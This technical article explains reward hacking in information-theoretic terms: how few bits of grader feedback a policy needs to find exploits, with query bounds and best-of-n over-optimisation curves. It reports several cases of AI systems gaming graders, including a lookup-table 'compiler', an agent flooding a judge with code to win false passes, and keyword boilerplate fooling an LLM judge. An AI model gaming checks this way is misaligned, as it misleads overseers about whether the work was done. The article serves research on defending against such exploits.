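# How few bits of grader feedback a policy needs to find reward exploits

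## What a grader's replies tell a policy, and how to count it

Much of the later training of language models uses automatic scores. A model, called the policy, writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The grader can be a set of unit tests, a rule that compares a final number with a reference solution, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. All of these make mistakes. An exploit is an answer, or a way of answering, that the grader scores higher than its quality warrants. Reward hacking is when a policy raises its score through exploits without doing the task.

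A policy normally cannot look inside its grader, so unless information leaks some other way, it learns about the grader's mistakes only from the replies to the answers it submits. Each submission is a query, and we can count how many queries the policy needs before it scores well without doing the task well. We can also measure how much information each reply gives, in bits. One bit is the information in a yes/no reply whose two outcomes are equally likely.

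In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answers, the grader's replies change the policy directly. The policy samples a group of answers to the same problem, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that training can repeat this cycle on the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. GRPO, an algorithm whose equations Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one program out of 16 passes, its weight in the update is a little under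 +4, and each failed program's weight is about −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### Three forms of reply

A grader's reply with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits. Suppose a coding model writes a function for each problem, and a grader runs 20 unit tests on it, each comparing the function's output for a known input with the expected output. The tests are hidden from the model. If the grader reports only whether all 20 passed, its reply has two possible values and carries at most 1 bit. If it reports how many passed, there are 21 possible values, from 0 to 20, and the limit is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. If it reports a separate result for each test, there are 2²⁰ possible replies and the limit is 20 bits. According to Lambert, all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit for the number of tests passed are both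 in ordinary use.

Li and colleagues trained the same models once with all-or-nothing scores and once with the share of tests passed, and found that the more detailed scores brought little or no improvement. In the groups that produced any update, 47.2% of programs had a pass rate between zero and full marks, so the pass rates did carry more information. But one 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.6% of new problems at the first attempt after training with all-or-nothing scores and 40.9% after training with pass rates, and another model did slightly worse with pass rates (44.2% against 46.4%). The extra bits were about the tests and only partly about the task. Partly passing programs pulled the updates in conflicting directions, and pass-rate scoring could favour a program that overfits the tests over a nearly correct one that needs a small repair.

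### The entropy of a reply

The figures of 1, 4.4 and 20 bits are ceilings. A reply reaches its ceiling only when all its possible values are equally likely. For the 20 separate verdicts, each test would have to be a coin toss independent of the other 19, whereas a program with a syntax error fails all of them together. For a yes/no reply the average is easy to compute. If the grader accepts a share p of the policy's answers, each reply carries on average

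H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, a quantity that information theorists call its entropy. At an acceptance rate of 50% this comes to exactly 1 bit. At 10% it is 0.47 bits. At 0.1% it is about 0.011 bits, so that some 88 replies together make up a single bit. In that last case a "pass" is worth almost 10 bits, but it comes once in a thousand submissions, and each "fail" is worth about 0.0014 bits because it was nearly certain beforehand. The formula is symmetric: a grader that accepts 99.9% of answers is equally uninformative.

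Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because a group of identical scores produces no update. Within that range, a yes/no reply carries between 0.72 and 1 bit.

Even replies that carry little information add up over a whole training run. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines on a fine-tuning method that uses few resources, estimates that a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each provides 320,000 bits, and that training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided 5.3 million. Both totals assume one full bit per answer. If the grader accepted only a tenth of the answers, the smaller total would drop to about 150,000 bits. That is still far more than the 20 bits needed to single out one item among a million, although a policy can only submit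 answers and cannot ask questions that split the possibilities in half.

### Transcripts and adaptive queries

A policy's transcript is the full sequence of replies it has received. With k yes/no replies there are at most 2ᵏ transcripts, which is 1,024 after ten replies and about a million after twenty. If everything else that influences the policy is fixed, including the training data, the order of the problems and the random numbers used for sampling, the transcript determines the final policy. Ten replies can therefore lead to at most 1,024 different final policies, even if the model has billions of parameters. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, applied the same count to analysts who repeatedly reuse a dataset. If the earlier results take k bits to write down, the next step of the analysis can start from at most 2ᵏ different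 sets of results.

They were concerned with adaptive queries, which someone chooses in light of earlier replies. The coding model queries adaptively if it rewrites its third program after learning that the second one failed, and non-adaptively if it writes ten programs and then submits them all. A fixed list of ten contains at most ten programs. An adaptive sequence splits in two at every reply, so its tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 places for a program, even though any single run visits only ten of them. A guarantee about the scores has to hold on every branch, which makes the scores much harder to keep reliable when the same tests are used adaptively. Reinforcement learning is adaptive throughout, because each new batch of answers comes from a policy that the earlier scores have changed.

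Lopsided replies reduce the number of possible transcripts, just as they reduce entropy. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI research agents submit up to 50 models and told them only whether each one beat the best so far. A run ended at the seventh improvement. There are about 14 million ways to reach that point, or about 24 bits, whereas 50 unrestricted yes/no replies would allow about 10¹⁵ transcripts.

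*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a short proof that choosing one of N finished candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the grader, so a choice among eight training runs conveys at most 3 bits. It adds that so few bits can still correspond to a large difference in score. For example, one bit is enough to choose between a policy that always exploits the grader and one that never does, provided both already exist.

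### Grader flaws and overfitting

A policy can score too well because the grader misgrades a whole type of answer, or because the policy has overfitted to the particular test items. The transcript count helps only with the second problem.

A grader flaw is a systematic error that makes the grader accept a type of wrong answer, even on new items. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately built a code checker with such a flaw. It took printed text as proof of correctness, so a function could pass by printing the expected result without returning it. The trick works on any new problem or test because the fault is in the checking. In one series, the buggy checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It still accepted 26 after Ray changed it to require returned values, and none once hidden tests were added.

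Overfitting is a score gain that comes from the particular test items and vanishes on fresh ones. For example, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build large systems against a visible set of tests, then ran a second set that the agents had not seen. One agent delivered a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible test inputs. It didn't need the grader's replies to write the table because it could read the tests. When the tests are hidden, as in the running example, the policy can learn about individual items only from the transcript, so the number of possible transcripts limits how far its score can rise above its score on fresh items.

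That limit applies to the gap between the grader's scores on old items and its scores on new ones. A program that exploits the printed-text bug scores equally well on both, so the limit holds but does not protect against the exploit. A system can have both a flawed judge and overfitting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that exploited a flaw in the judge by wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords the judge favoured. The paper also found overfitting, because tuning on a small calibration set substantially overstated how well the results held in general.

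Neither route requires the policy to know that an answer is an exploit. Ray assumes access only to repeated rewards, not to the grader's code. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) divide answers into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and show that the training objective is the total probability of acceptance. A policy that swaps correct answers for an equal share of accepted errors therefore leaves the objective unchanged. Reward alone can produce a drift towards exploits. During reinforcement learning with an early version of the grader in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent began inserting strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and won false passes. An agent can also pass wrongly without any such drift. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports an agent that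 wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. It passed anyway, and the paper treats the case as a weak grader, without evidence of deliberate exploitation.

### Finding an exploit, inflating a score, forming a habit

How much feedback a policy needs depends on what the feedback is supposed to achieve. Coming across an exploit can take almost none. When Ray drew on a fixed pool of answer templates, two queries to a buggy mathematics checker were enough in 94 of 100 trials, and four were enough in all of them. If those queries were random draws, roughly three in four templates must have been exploits. A policy whose exploits are rare has to search much longer.

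Many faint hints can be combined to inflate a score on a fixed set of items. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for dividing the prompts between two models, then using the replies to combine the rules by majority vote. They used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. For each benchmark, they took the 90th percentile across trials of the gap between scores on the reused items and on held-out ones. This gap averaged 4.14 percentage points across the benchmarks when the replies showed only new highest overall scores, and 8.36 points when they showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

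A policy has to be rewarded for an exploit repeatedly before the exploit becomes a habit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) first taught a small model to occasionally give empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They then trained it against language-model judges that accept such answers. An exploit took hold only after the judge had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times. Without the initial teaching, a run against one of these judges produced five empty answers of this kind in 76,800, and no habit formed.

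When a habit begins depends partly on how it is defined. Lyu and colleagues date the onset from a rise of five percentage points that lasts for two evaluations in a row, while Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, wait until half of all sampled answers are exploits. A policy that exploits more often at the start can still reach that stricter threshold later, because the choice and order of problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate also affect the timing.

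## One exploit hidden among many possible answers

Suppose a policy has 1,024 possible answers to a problem it cannot solve properly, and exactly one of them is an exploit. The grader passes only the exploit. Before the grader's first reply, every answer is equally likely to be the exploit.

### At least ten yes/no replies

Assume at first that the policy may ask any yes/no question about the exploit's location and must name the exploit at the end. Each transcript ends in one named answer. The exploit could be any of the 1,024 answers, so a scheme that never fails needs at least 1,024 different transcripts. Nine replies allow only 512 transcripts, so such a scheme needs at least ten replies in the worst case. With N possible answers, it needs at least log₂ N replies, rounded up.

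The average number of replies cannot fall below ten, even if the scheme stops early in lucky cases. Suppose the scheme takes ℓᵢ replies when the exploit is answer i. If fair coin tosses determined the replies, the scheme would follow the transcript for answer i with probability 2^(−ℓᵢ). These 1,024 probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/1,024, which requires the ℓᵢ to average at least 10. For example, a scheme that finds one answer after a single reply needs about eleven replies for nearly all the others.

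Ten yes-or-no replies are enough to find one exploit among 1,024 answers if each query can cover half of the remaining answers. The policy tests whether the exploit is among the first 512, then halves whichever group contains it, and so on. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of methods for testing many items in one pool, calls this binary splitting and proves that it finds one defective item among n in at most log₂ n tests, rounded up. A "no" helps as much as a "yes" because it places the exploit in the other half. The policy can also fix all ten queries in advance by numbering the answers from 0 to 1,023 in binary and using each query to find one digit of the exploit's number.

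Graders rarely check 512 answers at once. A mathematics checker would do so if it passed any response containing the right number, since a response could list 512 numbers. But a response listing all 1,024 would pass on the first try, which is a much easier exploit than the one in the puzzle.

### One answer per query

If each query tests one answer and the policy never repeats an answer, the exploit is equally likely to turn up on any of the 1,024 queries. Finding it therefore takes an average of (1 + 2 + … + 1,024)/1,024 = 512.5 queries.

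No strategy does better than this. Every reply before the first pass is a fail, so a strategy without randomness amounts to a fixed list of answers. When the exploit's position is random, every list without repeats takes 512.5 tries on average, and repeats only increase that number. A randomised strategy is a mixture of such lists, so it cannot do better. This reasoning from random problems to randomised strategies is Yao's minimax principle. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, applies it to "needle" functions, which are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, and gets an average of (N + 1)/2 queries for N points.

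The 512.5 replies together carry the same 10 bits as the ten replies of binary splitting, but the first carries only about 0.011 bits. Replies become more informative as failures rule out more answers, and with two answers left, a reply carries a full bit.

### A policy that samples its answers

A language model samples its answers instead of working through a list, so it may repeat one that has already failed. Let p be the exploit's base rate, the probability that the starting policy produces it in one sample, and assume the samples are independent.

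The policy always makes one query, and with probability 1 − p it misses and needs another m queries on average. The average wait is therefore m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. For p = 1/1,024 the average is 1,024 queries, about twice as many as for the policy with a list, because this policy doesn't keep track of its failures and can repeat them.

All n samples miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

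1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is also the chance that a batch of n answers contains the exploit when a system keeps only the top-scoring one. With p = 1/1,024, the chance passes 50% at 710 samples, reaches about 63% at 1,024 and passes 95% at 3,067. If the grader accepts only a share f of the attempts at an exploit, p gives way to the product pf, known as the exposure. An exploit with a base rate of 1/1,024 that passes one time in four takes 4,096 queries on average.

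The formulas assume that p stays constant until the first hit. That is reasonable for training methods such as GRPO as long as the exploit is the only way to pass, because a group of answers that all fail produces no update. If correct answers also pass, or the policy trains on other problems in between, p can rise or fall before the first hit.

How much information does the wait contain? The transcript is a run of fails followed by one pass, so its length describes it completely. Each reply carries H(p) bits and there are 1/p replies on average, so the entropy of the waiting time is

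H(p)/p = log₂(1/p) + ((1 − p)/p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

For small p the last term approaches log₂ e, or about 1.44. With p = 1/1,024 the total is about 11.4 bits.

If the policy picks uniformly among the 1,024 answers, ten of these bits identify the exploit. The remaining 1.4 bits reflect chance in the policy's sampling. Someone who sees only the replies cannot tell whether a fail ruled out a new answer or repeated an old one.

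| Base rate p | Average queries | Queries for a 95% chance | Entropy of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 5 | 2 bits |
| 1/32 | 32 | 95 | 6.4 bits |
| 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 3,067 | 11.4 bits |
| 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 3.14 million | 21.4 bits |

Halving a small base rate doubles the number of queries but adds only about one bit, so a search can take very many queries and still yield little information. The transcript of a search through roughly a thousand answers, such as "1,310 fails, then a pass", usually fits into two bytes. Counting bits therefore does little to help a trainer keep a policy from finding a rare exploit, because the search requires many submissions but few bits of feedback.

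### Partial credit

More detailed replies can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the exploit is a secret string of 20 binary digits, and the policy submits one string at a time. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings, and if the grader replies only pass or fail, the policy may have to try them all.

If the grader instead replies with the number of correct digits, the policy can submit any string, change each digit in turn, and keep each change that raises the count. It always submits the secret within 21 queries, one for the first string and one for each of the 20 digits. The table below compares four kinds of reply for the same string, using methods that Doerr describes for strings of any length.

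| Reply to each guess | Queries until the guess is right |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 524,288.5 on average, 1,048,576 at most |
| Number of correct digits | 21 at most |
| Number of correct digits before the first mistake | 11 on average, 21 at most |
| A verdict on every digit | 2 at most |

With the replies in the third row, the policy always knows which digit is the first wrong one and changes it. A random starting string averages ten wrong digits, so the policy needs eleven queries on average. For the last row, the grader can combine all its verdicts into a single score. If the digits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the policy can tell from the total which ones are correct.

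The number of correct digits can take 21 values, so a reply can carry up to 4.4 bits. Changing one digit at a time yields at most 1 bit per change, because the count can only go up or down by one. Four replies can distinguish at most 21⁴ strings, fewer than the 2²⁰ possible, so identifying the string takes at least five. Erdős and Rényi showed in 1963 that a number of random guesses proportional to n/log n is enough for a string of n digits. According to Doerr, the best known methods for long strings need about 2n/log₂ n guesses.

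The example favours partial credit because every correct digit raises the score, whatever the other digits are. An exploit that works only when several parts are in place would become just as easy to find if the grader rewarded each part separately. But a grader may also stop giving partial credit close to the goal. Doerr discusses "jump" functions, which count correct digits as before but give zero to every string with ℓ or fewer wrong digits, except the secret itself. A simple evolutionary algorithm, which changes digits at random and keeps improvements, gets stuck when ℓ + 1 digits are still wrong, because it has to correct them all in one step. Its average number of queries grows like n to the power ℓ + 1, where n is the number of digits. For n = 20 and ℓ = 2, that expression equals 8,000.

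Reinforcement learning is more like the evolutionary algorithm than an ideal questioner, because it also makes small changes to what already scores well. The lower bounds hold for every method, including reinforcement learning, but the short searches in the table require a policy that uses the replies well.

### Finding a good action by queries

The search for an exploit is a case of bandit learning, in which a learner chooses among actions and sees the reward of each one it tries. It doesn't know the reward function, only a class of functions that contains it. The query complexity of the class is the fewest queries (actions tried) a learner needs to find a nearly best action, whichever function in the class is the true one. *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension* (Amin, Kearns and Syed, 2010) is an early general analysis of this problem.

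The 1,024-answer puzzle corresponds to the class of reward functions that give 1 for one action and 0 for all others. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves that finding the good action among k takes (k + 1)/2 queries on average. The number of queries grows linearly with k because the learner can't infer from a failed action which of the others is good. A larger class that includes these k functions is at least as hard.

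Lattimore and colleagues show that a rough model of the rewards may not get around this. They describe each action by a list of d numbers, its features, and suppose that a weighted sum of the features predicts every reward to within an error ε. For a million actions and an error of 0.25, some sets of 1,769 features meet this condition, yet the learner still needs about half a million queries. The learner needs far fewer if the predictions are accurate and a good action is enough, even if it isn't the best. With 50 features and an error of 0.01, about 290 well-chosen queries are enough to find an action within roughly 0.22 of the best, however many actions there are, because a reply about one action also gives information about the others.

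Adaptivity helps when a reply changes which query is worth making next. If only one action is good, adaptivity doesn't help, because a fail rules out one candidate and leaves the rest equally likely. It helps a great deal when the grader reports how many digits are correct before the first mistake, since a guess reveals nothing about later digits. Doerr notes that for most problems the adaptive and non-adaptive query counts differ by large factors.

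The generalized maximin volume connects this theory to base rates. A learner chooses a probability distribution over actions, and an opponent then picks the function in the class for which that distribution is least likely to produce a nearly best action. The maximin volume γ is the highest probability of a nearly best action that the learner can guarantee, which is in effect the best base rate available to a sampler that doesn't know where the exploit is. If one of K actions is good, γ is 1/K. Hanneke and Wang (2026) point out in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* that with infinitely many actions γ is zero, because the good action can lie where the learner almost never samples, and that no algorithm can learn this class.

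For noisy rewards, Hanneke and Wang showed earlier that the number of queries needed grows at least like log(1/γ) and at most like 1/γ, apart from factors for accuracy. In the puzzle, the lower bound corresponds to the 10 bits that identify the exploit, and the upper bound to the thousand or so samples it takes to hit it. Where a problem falls between the two bounds depends on the structure of the class.

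For yes/no rewards, *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* characterises the smallest possible number of queries by a combinatorial measure related to the teaching dimension, which is roughly the number of examples a teacher needs to single out one function. For general rewards, it constructs classes for which the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to determine whether any learner succeeds.

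### Two queries and a very long computation

A search that needs few queries may still need a lot of computation. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove that for every positive integer n there is a finite class of reward functions, with values between 0 and 1, on a set of 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 actions, whose query complexity without noise is at most 2 for every level of accuracy and confidence. But a bandit learning algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n for all these classes exists only if RP = NP.

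NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". RP is the class of yes/no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm outputs "yes" at least half the time when the correct answer is "yes", and never when it is "no". Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

The construction hides the best action behind a logic puzzle. One special action returns a number between 1/4 and 1/2 whose digits encode a formula with n true/false variables and at most n² clauses. Another 2ⁿ actions stand for the possible assignments, and the last 2ⁿ are numbered 1 to 2ⁿ. In the relevant reward functions, one numbered action c gives a reward of 1. The only clue to c is the reward of c/2ⁿ⁺¹ for the first assignment that makes the formula true. All other actions give 0. The class also contains functions with no such c, for which the special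 action is best.

A learner with unlimited computing time queries the special action, decodes the formula and finds the first satisfying assignment without further queries. It then queries that assignment and reads off c. After these two queries it knows the best action, and a third query would collect the reward.

A fast learner would yield a fast test of whether a formula can be true. The test would run the learner, reply to the special action with the encoded formula and to every other action with 0, and check whether the learner ever tries a satisfying assignment. If one exists, the learner would have to try one in at least half of runs, because its chance of guessing c among 2ⁿ numbers is negligible. If none exists, the test never reports one. Deciding whether such formulas can be true is NP-complete, so a fast randomised test would put all of NP in RP.

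The theorem also shows that the difficulty arises only in the interaction, when the learner has to find out what to query. Other tasks on the same class are tractable. In time of order n², one algorithm can find a function in the class that fits all the rewards seen so far, and another can predict rewards as they come in with a bounded total error. If the learner already knows the function, finding its best action takes the same time up to logarithmic factors.

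Needing only two queries for more than 2ⁿ⁺¹ actions does not contradict the log₂ N bound, because that bound assumes yes/no replies and these replies carry more information. With n = 20, the formula can have 400 clauses of three terms each, so at 6 bits per term a single reply would carry up to 7,200 bits, while a pass/fail grader's reply carries at most one. With substantial random noise on the rewards, Brukhim and colleagues' construction needs on the order of n² queries instead of two, up to logarithmic factors, although the computation remains just as hard.

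Doerr describes a similar gap in an older example, the search for the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. With 50 points, a searcher can learn every connection in 1,225 queries and submit the best group in one more, but working out which group is best may take exponential time. Query and bit counts therefore set a minimum on the feedback a policy needs, but they don't guarantee that it can use that feedback in reasonable time.

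### Exploits in deliberately faulty checkers

In the puzzle, one answer in 1,024 is an exploit. Ray measured the search in the opposite case, where most wrong answers pass. He wrote faulty checkers for mathematics answers and for tool calls, which are structured messages that a model sends to other software, for instance to schedule a meeting. The mathematics checker took the first number in a response as the answer. The tool-call checker tested only whether the required fields were present, so a call with the wrong tool name or values could pass. A search program then submitted answers from his fixed pool of templates.

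The program found an exploit within two queries in 98 of 100 trials with the faulty tool-call checker, as well as in the 94 of 100 mathematics trials already mentioned. It found one within four queries in every trial of both kinds. With stricter versions of the checkers, it never found an exploit at any query budget.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ predicts similar numbers. For p, the table uses the checker's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted. In separate tests on wrong answers that Ray generated, this rate was 83.2% for mathematics and 86.9% for tool calls.

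| Faulty checker | p | Predicted hits within 2 queries | Observed | Predicted within 4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.832 | 97.2% | 94% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Tool calls | 0.869 | 98.3% | 98% | nearly 100% | 100% |

The mathematics result is somewhat low, but chance alone would produce 94 or fewer hits in about 6% of such series. The template pool may also have contained a smaller share of exploits than the generated answers. The 94 hits fit a rate of roughly three in four, at which the average search takes 1.3 queries and yields about one bit.

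These numbers measure how quickly a search succeeds when exploits are common. Ray deliberately put bugs in the checkers, and the pool already contained exploits. He did not train a language model, and he notes that his templates do not represent everything such a model might write. A language model has to produce the exploit itself, and its base rate can be thousands of times lower.

As Ray fixed bugs in the tool-call checker, finding an exploit by random search took more draws. Before the repairs, the checker accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls, so two random draws from those 500 would have had a better than 95% chance of including one it accepted. After four repairs, which covered tool names, argument values, extra fields and duplicate fields, it still accepted 62 of the 500, and reaching the same chance would have taken 23 draws. After a fifth repair, which required the response to be exactly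 one JSON object, it accepted none.

Feedback can also make exploits more common in later answers. When Ray kept the wrong answers that a faulty checker had accepted and made variations on them, every answer in the next round exploited the checker, up from 51% for mathematics and 89% for tool calls at the start. He also ran a minimal form of reinforcement learning that adjusted one number per template. With rewards from the faulty mathematics checker, training ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of the answers. With rewards from the strict checker, the average reward was 0.91 and the strict checker accepted 91% of the answers.

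In one test, Ray used the open-source checker math-verify without adding any bugs. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the correct value, but not in the marked final answer, where Ray's stricter rule requires it. Whether this is a bug depends on what users want the checker to accept. Under Ray's rule, random draws from the 60 answers would find an exploit within two queries 31% of the time, and it would take 17 queries to reach a 95% chance.

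## Picking the best of n answers with a reward model

Best-of-n selection samples n answers to a prompt from a fixed policy, scores each one with a reward model and returns the answer with the highest score. This takes exactly n non-adaptive queries per prompt. Nothing is trained, so the scores for one prompt don't affect the answers to the next.

A reward model's score can take many values, so 1,000 scores could carry thousands of bits. But picking the best of n answers keeps only the winner's position, which carries at most log₂ n bits, or about 10 for n = 1,000.

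### How far selection moves the answers

The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the returned answers and the base policy's answers. It is the average of ln(p/q) over returned answers, where p is an answer's probability under selection and q is its probability under the base policy. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For example, changing a fair coin into one that always lands heads gives a KL divergence of ln 2 nats (about 0.69), which is exactly 1 bit.

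For best-of-n, only the ranking matters. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. The winner ranks below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the winners is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats. For n = 1,000 this comes to 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. It is less than the 10 bits of the winner's position because the factor reaches 1,000 only at the very top of the ranking. At the 99.9th percentile it has already dropped to about 368.

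Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better answer almost every time and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact if the policy rarely writes the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, which is less than 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

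The factor nuⁿ⁻¹ also means that selection can make no answer more than n times as likely as before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n returns only answers that the base policy produces. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a reinforcement learner samples from its own changing policy, whereas best-of-n always samples from the base policy.

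### A rare exploit among the candidates

A factor of 1,000 is still enough to make a rare exploit common. An exploit with a base rate of 0.1% appears at least once in 1,000 samples with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, and selection returns it whenever it has the highest score. Raising the exploit's share of answers from 0.1% to 63% takes at least 3.7 nats of KL divergence, which is less than the 5.9 nats that best-of-1,000 allows.

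A simple example illustrates the effect on quality. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the reward model scores every answer perfectly, except that it gives its top score to an exploit with a base rate of 0.1% and a true quality of 0.

| n | Chance that the exploit wins | Average quality without the exploit | Average quality with it |
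|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.85 | almost 0 |

Average quality peaks near n = 130, where the exploit is picked only about one time in eight. At that point, another candidate adds very little quality but raises the chance of picking the exploit by almost 0.1 percentage points. If a repair made the exploit a hundred times rarer, the peak would move to roughly n = 7,000.

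### Selecting for random error

Even a reward model with no systematic flaw makes random errors, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

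Suppose each score is the answer's quality plus an independent error, and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The chance that an error exceeds tσ falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among n answers, the expected number of errors that large is therefore about n·e^(−t²/2), which drops to one when t = √(2 ln n). The largest error thus grows like

σ√(2 ln n)

This expression is also an upper bound on the average largest error. For n = 1,000, the bound is 3.7σ and the actual average is 3.2σ. With a million candidates, the average rises only to about 4.9σ.

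If quality is normally distributed as well, the amount by which the top score exceeds the average divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, the top-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above average, and half of that, 2.3, reflects true quality. Random error of this kind makes selection less effective, but the true quality of the selected answer keeps rising with n.

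Heavy-tailed error is worse because the largest error grows much faster with n. Suppose the chance of an error above t falls like 1/t³. The largest of n errors is then around n^(1/3), which is 10 for a thousand answers and 100 for a million. Among a million answers, the second-largest error is around 80. That gap of 20 is much larger than quality differences of a few units, so the answer with the largest error gets picked almost regardless of its quality. As n grows, the average quality of the picked answer falls back to that of a random answer, unless quality has an equally heavy tail.

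A limit on the KL divergence doesn't prevent this when a policy can shift probability freely. With the same error distribution, errors above a million have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that gives answers with such errors 0.1% of its probability moves only about 0.03 nats from the base, yet its average score rises by at least 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showing that heavy-tailed errors can defeat KL penalties in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n with a fixed n is safer in this respect, because it cannot multiply a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by more than n.

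If the reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, even heavy-tailed errors can only bring the quality of the selected answers back down to the base policy's average. Quality falls below that average only if selection favours worse-than-average answers, as it does when answers exploit the reward model instead of doing the task.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They used it to label which answer in each pair was better, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally,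 they selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

The average gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the base policy's score set to zero, the curve for best-of-n was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

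Light-tailed errors should produce the αd term, because both d and the largest of n normally distributed values grow roughly like the square root of ln n. Normally distributed error alone could not have made the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the βd² term mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

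The curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. A curve that peaked at n = 32 would therefore return to the base policy's level only at about n = 60,000.

β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger reward models therefore allowed more selection before the gold score began to fall, and reached higher gold scores overall. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size had almost no effect on where the gold score peaked, with 1.2-billion- and 6-billion-parameter policies peaking at nearly the same divergence.

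The curve is an average over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. When a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked the answers, the best of 10 was a sponge (gold score 0.48), the best of 100 was a tornado (−0.34), and the best of 30,000 was a pothole (0.55). The gold model thus gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge, which is the right answer. The gold model is an imperfect grader too, and the experiments could not measure how far its scores differ from what people want.

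Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much selection a given amount of training data can support. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers and say nothing about the rest. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

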